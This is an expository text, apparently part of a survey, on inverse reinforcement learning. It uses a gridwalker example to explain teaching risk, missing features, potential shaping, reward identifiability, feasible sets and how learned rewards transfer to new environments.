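$w^*$ splits into a part that lies in the directions the learner can see and a part at right angles to them. The teaching risk is the length of the second part, so it runs from 0 (nothing that matters is hidden) to 1 (everything that matters is hidden). When $A$ only deletes features, the risk is the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights. With distance divided by 6, the walker's weights are −6 for distance and −20 for wetness, a vector of length 20.9. Deleting wetness gives a risk of 20/20.9, or 0.96, and deleting distance gives 6/20.9, or 0.29.

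Haug and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a guarantee. If the learner's feature expectations, as it sees them, are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then

$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)|<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;w^*)\cdot D.$$

Here $D$ is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any direction visible to the learner, which is 1 when $A$ only deletes features. The proof divides the difference between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations into a visible part, of length at most $\varepsilon/\sigma(A)$, and an invisible part, of length at most $D$. Since $w^*$ has length 1, the visible part changes the value by at most its own length. The invisible part changes it by at most its length times $\rho$.

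For the walker without a wet feature, $D$ is about 9.5, and the theorem's bound on the loss is about 191 in the original units even if the match is perfect, which again exceeds the gap of 169 between the expert and the worst possible policy. But a learner that matches only distance can still do very badly. Suppose the walker goes straight into the middle wet cell and then steps back and forth between it and the cell next to the target. Its distance total is 19.06, almost the same as the expert's 19.52, but it is in the water half the time and never reaches the target. This policy's true value is about −104.

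#### A corridor seen through one cell

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells whose rewards, before scaling, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step, though from an end cell it can only move inward. The true features are indicators for the five cells, but the learner sees only the middle cell's indicator. That indicator has zero weight, so the learner sees no feature that affects the reward, and the teaching risk is 1.

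The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left and then alternates between the first two. Both visit the middle cell equally often and at the same times, so the learner can't tell them apart and could produce either one even if it matches the expert perfectly. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are as follows.

| Demonstrated policy | Its value | Policy that looks the same to the learner | Its value |
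|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 6.2 | Go left, then alternate between cells 1 and 2 | −6.2 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 2.1 | Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 2 and 3 | −2.1 |

An expert who knows what the learner can see might therefore demonstrate the second policy, which is worse than the first but limits how badly the learner can do.

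The expert also looks irrational to such a learner. A positive reward for the middle cell would favor returning there as often as possible, and a negative one would favor keeping away, but the best policy does neither. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal expert looks suboptimal under every informative reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. Small grids don't satisfy that condition, but the walker with only a distance feature shows the same effect. Haug and colleagues also prove that if the risk is small, some reward the learner can express makes the expert nearly optimal.

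#### Tests on larger grids

Haug and colleagues tested how well the risk predicts performance on a 20 by 20 grid divided into 100 regions, each with its own indicator and a random reward. They gave each learner between 1 and 100 random combinations of the indicators, and the learner used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to match an optimal expert. Performance varied less among learners as the risk fell. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general."

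Learners with a high risk did better when $\gamma$ was larger. Haug and colleagues' explanation is that a patient agent only needs to know about one good region, even a distant one, while an impatient agent must recognize good regions nearby. The bounds do not predict this improvement, since both allow larger losses as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

An expert who can give the learner new features, for example by adding a sensor to a car, can also use the teaching risk to choose them. At each round, Haug and colleagues' greedy method adds the available feature that reduces the risk most. On a 10 by 10 grid with a few very good regions and a few obstacles, the first feature it added was usually for one of these. In another test, with 70 random features, it clearly beat adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature and kept the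 best, but that method is far slower and requires knowing the learner's algorithm.

The greedy method is demanding too, because somebody must know the true weights. A designer who forgot about wetness can't calculate the risk of having forgotten it. The risk also measures how much weight is hidden from the learner, not how useful the missing features are. If the learner had neither of the walker's features, the method would add wetness first because its weight is larger. Until the next round, the learner would know to stay dry but have no reason to walk to the target.

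### Detecting the misfit

A learner without access to the true weights can still check how well its features explain what the expert did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, with a seven-joint robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The learner has three features: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), the distance from the table, and how far the arm comes inside a set radius around a laptop. A person who guides the arm to keep coffee off their clothes cares about none of these, but an ordinary method will still return the weights that fit best.

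Bobu and colleagues use a soft-optimal model of the person with an adjustable confidence $c$. In terms of reward, it is

$$P(\text{path}\mid w,c)\;\propto\;e^{\,c\,w\cdot\Phi(\text{path})},$$

where $\Phi$ holds the path's feature totals. At $c=0$ the person moves at random, and a very large $c$ describes someone who almost never errs. (It is the reciprocal of the randomness parameter $\beta$ that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use.) Designers normally fix $c$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights, using Bayes' rule over 19 weight vectors and nine levels of confidence from 0.01 to 100. All the weight vectors have length 1, since doubling the weights and halving $c$ would change nothing. If every weight vector fits only at low confidence, the robot probably lacks a feature.

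The walker shows why this works. Suppose the learner knows that distance is bad and compares only three routes, the direct one and the detours over the top and round the bottom. With distance as the only feature, the probability of the expert's route is

$$\frac{e^{-26c}}{e^{-10c}+2e^{-26c}},$$

which is highest, at one third, when $c=0$. The best explanation available is that the expert chose at random. With the wet feature and the expert's own weights, the direct route's total falls to −30, and the probability of the expert's route rises toward one half as $c$ grows. A single demonstration favors this explanation by at most 3 to 2, but ten of them favor it by 58 to 1.

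#### Twelve people and a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand in four situations.

| What people tried to do | Does the robot have the feature? | Inference from single demonstrations | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Correct with high confidence for 10 of 12 | Correct with lower confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, low confidence | No clear weights, even lower confidence |
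| The same, from another starting position | No | For some, "avoid the laptop" with high confidence; for others, low confidence | Low confidence, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No single clear answer | Correct with fairly high confidence |

The first two situations went as intended. In the third, some people's paths avoided both the laptop and their own body, so the robot was confident but wrong. The paths that ignored the laptop revealed the error, but a designer who had collected only paths that avoided both would have had no warning.

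In the fourth situation, the robot had the right feature, but its form didn't match how people move. The feature adds up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path drops straight down to the table and then slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. A single demonstration of this kind looks like a mild misfit even though no feature is missing.

#### Learning from pushes

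The earlier *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm while it is working. In its main example, someone pushes the arm away from their body, which also happens to lower it. A robot with a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to the person would learn to keep closer to the table.

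The arm has to respond while it is moving, so the researchers use a quick estimate of confidence. They compare the actual push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

$$\hat c=\frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Take a simple case with two dimensions, in which only the downward part of a push affects the distance from the table. A push of 1 down and 3 sideways gives a confidence of 0.11, because pushing straight down would have had the same effect with much less effort. With only half a unit sideways, the confidence is 4. The robot then estimates the probability that the push concerned a feature it has, and scales back its learning accordingly.

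To calibrate this, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. Confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. When it lacked that feature, the pushes still noticeably changed the features it did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up preferences the participants did not have.

A later user study again had 12 participants, most of whom had a technical background. Each participant corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot lacked. They did every task with two robots, one that always trusted their corrections and one that estimated its confidence. When the feature was missing, the second robot's behavior ended up significantly closer to the target behavior, and its weights changed less during the task. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference, although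 with only 12 people the study could have missed a small disadvantage to estimating confidence.

In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot. They did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, and the robot would still need the missing feature to learn what participants wanted.

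### What low confidence does not reveal

Low confidence can come from a missing feature or from a careless person. Bobu and colleagues regard the difficulty of telling the two apart as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and expect it to be worse with more expressive features. With such features, some reward will explain each demonstration fairly well, and only many varied demonstrations can show that no single reward explains them all. State-action indicators are the extreme case, because they can make almost any expert look optimal. Confidence then stays high whatever the designer has overlooked. A designer who uses a short list of features is more likely to leave out something the expert cares about, but is also more likely to notice the omission.

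The model of the person may also be wrong. Bobu and colleagues' method can't distinguish a missing feature from human mistakes that don't follow the soft-optimal pattern.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses a different warning sign. Its method starts with a set of possible weights and shrinks the set with each correction. If no weights in the starting set fit the person, the method provably ends up at the edge of the set, so an estimate close to the edge suggests a problem. But the cause could be a starting set that is too narrow rather than a missing feature. If the walker's designer had allowed wetness weights only down to −10, the estimate would end up at the edge even though both features were present.

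The feature might also be present but faulty. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned a feature while a vase was standing on a laptop. When the laptop moves and the vase doesn't, the robot has no way to determine which object the feature should depend on. A robot that treats every misfit as a missing feature would keep adding new ones, which could lead it to learn from coincidences. The paper's method first tests whether an existing feature depends on the object that moved, and retrains that feature if so.

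#### Doctors' errors or missing records

It can be impossible to tell from the data whether an expert erred or the learner lacks information. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but nobody records the blood pressure. With an ordinary method, B would appear to be the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions would appear to be mistakes, and this explanation fits the data exactly as well as the true one.

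Adding indicators doesn't help in this case. An indicator for each recorded state still can't separate two patients whose records are identical.

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors decided well and calculate how much information must be missing for the decisions to look nearly optimal. They first fit a flexible neural-network reward to the recorded data. They then freeze it and add a separate adjustment for each patient, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small. They use the average size of the adjustments to measure how much is missing. The penalty is essential because a large enough adjustment could reproduce any sequence of actions.

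The method was tested on a cancer treatment simulator, where features could be hidden on purpose, and on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure.

| Data set | What the learner sees | Expert actions matched without adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All features but one | 93.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 0.91 |
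| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 13.66 |

Within each data set, the adjustment grows when useful features are removed and hardly changes when weakly predictive ones are added. In intensive care, the adjustment is sizable even when the learner has all 14 clinical variables and the time. This could be because clinicians saw things at the bedside that nobody recorded, or because they disagreed or made mistakes. The adjustment measures the amount of missing information only if the clinicians were near-optimal, and it doesn't identify what was missing.

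A similar ambiguity affects features the learner does have. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Their model gives each feature its own level of attention, which multiplies its weight:

$$P(\text{path})\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i c_i\,w_i\,\Phi_i(\text{path})\Big).$$

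The demonstrations depend only on the product $c_iw_i$. If this product is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care a great deal but have been too busy with the cup to show it. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish these two cases, so Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature and ask for new demonstrations.

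## How many different rewards fit the same demonstrations

The reward is still ambiguous even when the learner has every feature it needs and unlimited demonstrations. Any constant reward, including zero, fits all behavior, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change any decision.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a much larger family of harmless changes. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, called its potential. Then add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

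$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma E[\Psi(s')]-\Psi(s).$$

Along any path, this adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. With discounting, the two amounts cancel exactly, leaving only the potential of the starting state. The value of every policy from state $s$ therefore falls by the same amount, $\Psi(s)$, so the best policy does not change.

On the five-by-five grid, suppose that the three wet cells have a potential of 10 and all other cells have a potential of 0. Moving from a dry cell into the water then adds 9 to the reward, and moving out one step later subtracts 10. On the direct route, the reward for stepping into the water rises from −3 to 6, and the reward for stepping out falls from −22 to −32. The direct route is still worth about −25.2 and the expert still goes round, even though someone reading these rewards might conclude that the walker enjoys stepping into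 puddles.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change other than shaping or positive scaling can alter the optimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge of the transitions. In a single known environment, more changes are safe. For example, raising the wet penalty from 20 to 59 is not potential shaping, but it leaves the expert's route optimal on this grid. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

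### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

A soft-optimal expert reveals more about the reward than an exactly optimal one, because the frequency of each action carries information. For example, the zero reward no longer fits unless the expert moves completely at random.

Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Substituting $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma E[V(s')]$ and rearranging gives the reward:

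$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma E[V(s')].$$

With unlimited demonstrations, a designer can work out $\pi$ and the transition probabilities. Only $V$ is missing, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the demonstrations contain no information about it. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and use it in place of $V(s)$. The soft value equation for the resulting reward gives

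$$\log\sum_a e^{r(s,a)+\gamma E[v(s')]}=\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)}=v(s),$$

because the action probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ is the soft value function of the reward it produced, and $\pi$ is that reward's soft-optimal policy. Two different choices of $v$ give rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

On the grid, 25 of the 100 state-action weights therefore stay undetermined, however much data we collect about this walker. They correspond to the values $v(s)$, one for each cell.

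Different rewards can fit the same demonstrations because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads. If the walker goes up from some cell $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as often as it goes right, the action value of going up must be higher by 1. That could be because the move itself earns more reward or because it leads to a more valuable cell.

A second walker with the same rewards but a different discount factor can separate these explanations, because it weights future rewards differently. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different discount factors or sets of transitions determine the reward up to a constant. On the grid, any two different positive discount factors are enough, which reduces the 25 undetermined numbers to 1.

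A known deadline can also help identify the reward. On the last move there is no later choice to consider, so the walker's preferences depend on the immediate reward and the value of the final state. A result from Cao and colleagues implies that seven-step trips would determine the grid's 100 rewards up to a constant, provided the designer knows the value of each final state and sees how the walker's choices change as the deadline approaches.

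### How features remove the freedom

A short list of features can remove ambiguity without any extra data, because the learner considers only weighted sums of those features. Changing the weights by $\xi$ has no effect on a soft-optimal expert's behavior exactly when the resulting change in reward is potential shaping. That requires some function $v$ with

$$\xi\cdot\phi(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma E[v(s')]\qquad\text{for every state and action.}$$

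Distance and wetness depend only on the cell, so the left side is the same for all four moves from a given cell. The right side must be too, so all the cells the walker can reach in one move from that cell have the same $v$. Applying this to every cell shows that $v$ is the same across the whole grid, so the only possible shaping change is a constant. Distance and wetness are both zero at the target, so that constant must be zero. Both entries of $\xi$ must then be zero, which means neither weight is ambiguous.

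The same reasoning gives the number of undetermined directions for the other feature sets, assuming the expert is soft-optimal with a known noise level.

| Features | Weights | Undetermined directions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and wetness | 2 | 0 |
| Seven distance bins | 7 | 1 |
| State indicators | 25 | 1 |
| State-action indicators | 100 | 25 |

The bins and the state indicators each leave one direction undetermined because each can represent a constant reward. The large increase in undetermined directions comes from letting the reward depend on the action. Having many weights is not enough to cause it, since the state indicators also have many weights and leave only one direction undetermined.

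State indicators don't always do this well. Suppose there were no absorbing target and the walker had to change cells at every step. If the cells were colored like a chessboard, the walker would alternate between black and white. Adding 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtracting $1/\gamma$, about 1.11, from that of every white cell would not change the walker's behavior. Cao and colleagues use this kind of pattern in a proof about when a reward can be recovered.

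Task-specific features can create ambiguity too. Suppose that the designer adds a progress feature, $d(s)-d(s')$, which is 1 when the walker gets one cell closer to the target. One walker has a weight of −1 on distance and 0 on progress, while another has 0 on distance and 9 on progress. The difference between their rewards is

$$9\big(d(s)-d(s')\big)+d(s)=10\,d(s)-\gamma\cdot 10\,d(s'),$$

which is potential shaping. A walker who dislikes being far away therefore behaves exactly like one who enjoys getting closer, and the demonstrations cannot determine how to divide the weight between the two features.

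Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The weight directions that the demonstrations cannot determine are exactly those that change the reward by potential shaping, ignoring state-action pairs that never occur. Moving the weights in these directions does not change the learner's loss.

They also prove that the flat directions don't depend on the true weights, so a designer who knows the transitions can find them before collecting any demonstrations. The designer can do this by simulating a random walker and looking for combinations of features that never make one move better than another. The designer can then drop a redundant feature, such as progress.

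### When the expert makes no mistakes

Demonstrations from an exactly optimal expert reveal much less about the same two weights. They show only that the wet penalty is more than about 13 times the distance penalty, or 16 times without discounting. Watching the expert start from every cell would not set an upper limit on this ratio, because once the wet penalty is this large, stepping into the water to save distance is not worthwhile from any cell.

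A soft-optimal walker's occasional wet trips provide the missing information about the wet penalty. In the undiscounted model of whole routes, with a distance weight of −1, a wet penalty of 17 makes the detour over the top 2.7 times as likely as the direct route. A penalty of 20 makes it 55 times as likely, and 22 makes it 403 times as likely. In principle, counting trips gives the penalty exactly, but distinguishing 20 from 22 would take hundreds of trips, because even the walker with a penalty of 20 takes the direct route on only about one trip in 110.

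This precision depends on knowing how noisy the expert is. If the noise parameter $\beta$ is unknown, the data determine the size of the weights only relative to $\beta$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat $\beta$ as known.

Choices can look noisy even when nobody makes a mistake. Rawat and Rust explain the economists' interpretation, in which each action has an extra reward that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the person choosing can see. For example, a walker might go through the water because they are hot that day. If these extra rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look soft-optimal to an observer even though each one is optimal for the person making it.

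### A unique reward can still be wrong

If the designer supplies distance but not wetness, there is only one weight, and the demonstrations determine it. Suppose the soft-optimal walker with a wet penalty of 20 makes many trips, and the learner's model includes only the direct route and the two detours. Each detour is $e^4$ times as common as the direct route and adds 16 to the distance total. The weight $w$ must therefore satisfy $e^{16w}=e^4$, which gives $w=0.25$.

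That reward reproduces the frequency of all three routes exactly, but it has the wrong sign. A planner that used it on the full grid would send the walker to a far corner and keep it there. When the model includes every possible path, again only one weight fits. That weight is weakly negative, and the reward still leaves out the water.

Comparing feature sets therefore requires both the number of undetermined directions and the representation error. Using distance as the only feature leaves no directions undetermined but gives a representation error of 15. State-action indicators leave 25 directions undetermined but have no representation error, so the expert's true reward is among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations.

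### Keeping every reward that fits

Some researchers prefer not to choose a single reward. They ask for the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal:

$$\mathcal R=\{\,r:\;V_r(\pi_E)=\max_\pi V_r(\pi)\,\}.$$

When the features are distance and wetness, the rewards that fit the walker's demonstrations form a wedge, bounded by the 13-to-1 ratio of penalties and including the pair where both penalties are zero. When distance is the only feature, only the zero reward fits.

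Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that linear features can reduce the feasible set to the zero reward. For example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two wines and the cheaper of two loaves, and the learner's only feature is price. A positive weight explains the wine and a negative weight explains the bread, so only a weight of zero fits both choices. A designer who gets this result knows that a feature is missing or that the expert is not optimal. This result never occurs with state-action indicators if the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

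Estimating the whole feasible set is impractical when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of observations of the expert must grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the learner can ask a deterministic expert what it would do in any state and known features describe both the rewards and the transitions. A short list of features would therefore not reduce the observations needed for the robot arm with 10 million positions. If the designer already knows the expert's policy, the exploration needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The set is also infinite, so no program can list it.

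Their alternative is to score individual rewards. A reward's compatibility depends on the gap between the best possible value under that reward and the value of the expert's policy. A gap of zero means the reward is in the feasible set, and a small gap means it almost is. The table gives the gap for several candidate rewards on the grid, with $\gamma=0.9$.

| Weight on distance | Weight on wetness | Value of the expert's route | Best possible value | Gap |
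|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | −19.5 | −19.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −10 | −19.5 | −17.1 | 2.4 |
| −1 | 0 | −19.5 | −9.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 19.5 | 57.1 | 37.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment, estimates the gap for any reward the designer proposes, and accepts the reward if the gap is below a threshold. It needs only two values for each candidate, so it doesn't require the expert's behavior in every state. When features describe the rewards and transitions, the amount of exploration needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

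But the score does not remove the ambiguity. The zero reward gets a perfect score, and dividing any reward by 1,000 divides its gap by 1,000. Lazzati and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1, but that range still includes very small rewards. The method is most useful for testing rewards that the designer already has reason to consider.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to experts who fall short of optimal by between two known limits, $L$ and $U$. If the walker might fall short by up to 3, a wet penalty of 10 becomes acceptable, because its gap is 2.4. A lower limit above zero is useful because it excludes the zero reward, under which no expert can fall short. The extension also covers learners that cannot explore for themselves, for example because exploring would be dangerous, but so far only for small state spaces.

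### Choosing one reward by normalization

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by adding a condition that only one of the equivalent rewards satisfies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes this approach, called normalization, in a method named GenPQR. For each state, the designer fixes a weighted average of the rewards for the available actions:

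$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

The designer chooses the averaging weights $\mu$ and the required average $g$. On the grid, this gives 25 conditions, exactly enough to determine the 25 undetermined numbers. Designers often put all the weight on a single action, such as doing nothing, and set its reward to zero.

GenPQR assumes a soft-optimal expert and finds the reward in three steps.

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $u(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This is already one of the rewards that fit.
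2. Use regression to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ and then following $\mu$, when the reward is $u-g$.
3. Set $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)Q(s,a')+g(s)$.

The grid has no "do nothing" action, so suppose the designer sets the reward for moving up to zero everywhere. Moving right into the water from the cell in row 3, column 2 then has a reward of about −23.5. Under the walker's true reward, moving up and moving right from that cell both earn −3, and the penalty for the water comes on the next step. The normalized reward predicts the walker's behavior on this grid perfectly, but it isn't the walker's true reward, which doesn't assign zero to moving up.

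Real outcome data can provide a better-justified condition. If hospital records show the average outcome for patients in each state under the doctors' usual decisions, the designer can set $\mu$ to the doctors' policy and $g$ to that average. In an experiment with 20 actions, adding such data gave more accurate estimates of the reward than methods that relied only on behavior and a fixed reference action.

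A reward doesn't need to be normalized if it is only used to compare policies in the same environment. Shaping changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies is the same under all the equivalent rewards. The logarithm of the cloned policy is good enough for this purpose. Normalization matters when the transitions or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

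The method cannot test whether the expert is soft-optimal, because every policy that gives each action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. This includes the policy of a person who chooses in a completely different way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that in such cases the normalized reward is still well defined but may not be the person's actual reward.

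### Learning from people known to be imperfect

Imperfect demonstrators can narrow down the reward in ways that an optimal one can't. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer can put an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behavior falls short of optimal. This gives a set of feasible rewards for each demonstrator, and the learner keeps only the rewards that belong to every set. Adding a demonstrator can never make the resulting set larger.

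Suppose a second walker takes the direct route, and the designer knows this loses at most 6 compared with the best route. With the distance weight fixed at −1, the optimal first walker's behavior shows that the wet penalty $p$ is at least about 12.9 but gives no upper limit. The second walker's loss is $0.81p-10.47$, so $p$ can be at most about 20.3.

Kim and colleagues also give conditions under which no demonstrator has to be near-optimal, as long as the group covers enough of the task. They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The gap between the truly optimal behavior and the best possible behavior under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy method that pooled all the demonstrations, the gap barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

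A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, and Kim and colleagues' constraints don't rule one out. From the remaining rewards, they therefore choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor baseline policy by the widest margin.

The method also works only if the declared limits are correct. If the designer had said that the second walker loses at most 5, the upper limit on the wet penalty would have been about 19.1, which excludes the true penalty of 20. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking the results on held-out data.

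## Using the learned reward in unseen states and new environments

A designer who uses the learned reward only where the expert gave demonstrations can tolerate most of this ambiguity, but the point of learning a reward is usually to use it elsewhere. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax has varied too little for past behavior to show what a lower one would do. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and calculated how people with those preferences would respond to other rates.

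Researchers have long expected rewards to transfer better than policies. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a slight change in the environment can make a policy unusable, while a reward probably "simply needs to be extended to any new states." How well the reward extends depends on the features and on what has changed. The walker might start from a cell the expert never entered, the wet patch might move, or a new fence or a strong wind might make the same moves lead to different places.

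### Cells the expert never entered

The expert's route leaves 16 of the 25 cells unvisited, 3 wet and 13 dry. If the features are distance and wetness, the two weights give all 16 a reward, because the designer can compute both features from the map. A walker who starts in the bottom left corner can then plan a dry route of six moves along the bottom row, although nobody demonstrated it.

With state indicators, each unvisited cell has its own weight, and no demonstration passes through the cell, so the method's own settings largely determine the weight. Suppose that the designer uses maximum causal entropy with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights. The updates then stop when $\mu_{E,i}-\mu_i(\pi)=\lambda w_i$ for every cell $i$, where $\mu_i$ counts discounted visits. The expert's count is zero in an unvisited cell, so

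$$w_i=-\frac{\mu_i(\pi)}{\lambda}.$$

Every unvisited cell that the learner can reach gets a negative weight. The size of the weight depends on how often the learner would visit the cell under its policy, not on whether the cell is wet, so a dry cell next to the start can easily get a worse reward than a wet cell farther away. Without the penalty, these weights would fall forever, because a soft-optimal learner always has some chance of entering those cells.

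Setting unknown rewards to zero is no safer. Suppose a designer knew the true rewards of the nine visited cells, which range from −5 to 0, and set the other 16 to zero. The best plan from the start would then be to step down into the nearest unvisited cell and stay there.

### A patch that moves

Now suppose the wet patch shifts up one row, to cover rows 1 to 3 of column 3. Even a learner that had recovered all 25 state rewards exactly would still penalize rows 2 to 4. If it went over the top, as the expert did, it would now get wet in row 1. That route has a value of about −32.6, worse than the −25.2 for wading straight through the patch.

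A learner with a wet feature recomputes it from the new map, so the penalty moves with the water. This learner passes just below the patch in six moves, for a value of −14.0. A distance feature is likewise recomputed if the target moves.

A new layout can still expose an error in the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm made a wet cell as bad as about 59 cells of distance, whereas the expert's figure was 20. This error did no harm on the original grid. If the grid is stretched to nine rows and the patch to seven, with the start and target in the middle row, going round takes 12 moves and is worthwhile only if the wet penalty is above about 27. The expert would wade through, but the learner would go round and lose about 5.9.

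### When the same moves lead elsewhere

Potential shaping can become harmful when the transitions change. In the earlier example, it added 9 to the reward for moving into the water and subtracted 10 from the reward for moving out of it.

A learner with state-action indicators assigns the extra 9 to moving right from the last dry cell, rather than to arriving in the next cell. If someone puts up a fence at the edge of the water, that move leaves the walker in place but still earns 6 instead of −3. The best plan under this reward is to push against the fence forever. That plan's true value from the start is −31, compared with −19.5 for the detour, which the fence doesn't block.

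*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes this problem. It arises because a shaping term written as a function of the state and action builds in the old transitions. If the reward depended on the cell where the walker actually ended up, pushing against the fence would earn −3 and the shaping terms would cancel under any transitions.

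A change in the discount factor can also prevent the cancellation. With a factor of 0.5, the walker gains 9 for entering the water and loses a discounted 5 for leaving it, a net gain of 4 from every dip. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward learned under one set of transitions may have the wrong optimal policies under another. It also proves that the same problem arises when the discount factor changes, for any model that predicts the same behavior with or without potential shaping.

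*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the transferred reward is defined only after a normalization is fixed, so the choice of normalization matters for transfer.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' solution was to let the reward depend only on the state. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a network much as GAIL does, but the network's score for a move from $s$ to $s'$ has two separate parts:

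$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and the designer keeps only $g$. If the true reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

The transfer guarantee also requires all states in the original environment to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The walker's grid meets this condition, partly because bumping into a wall leaves the walker in place. The chessboard example from the previous section does not, because every move from a white cell leads to a black one. The bonus for black cells did no harm there, but in a new environment where the walker can stand still, it would make the walker stop on a black cell.

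Fu and colleagues also state that a reward that works under all transitions must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards that depend on the state and action, but it can't hold for rewards that also depend on the next state, because shaping terms written in that form always cancel.

State-only rewards transferred much better than state-action rewards in experiments with AIRL. In small random environments with 16 states, a state-only reward gave optimal behavior under new transitions, while a state-action reward did only slightly better than moving at random. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Methods that learned state-action rewards, and a policy copied with GAIL, led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

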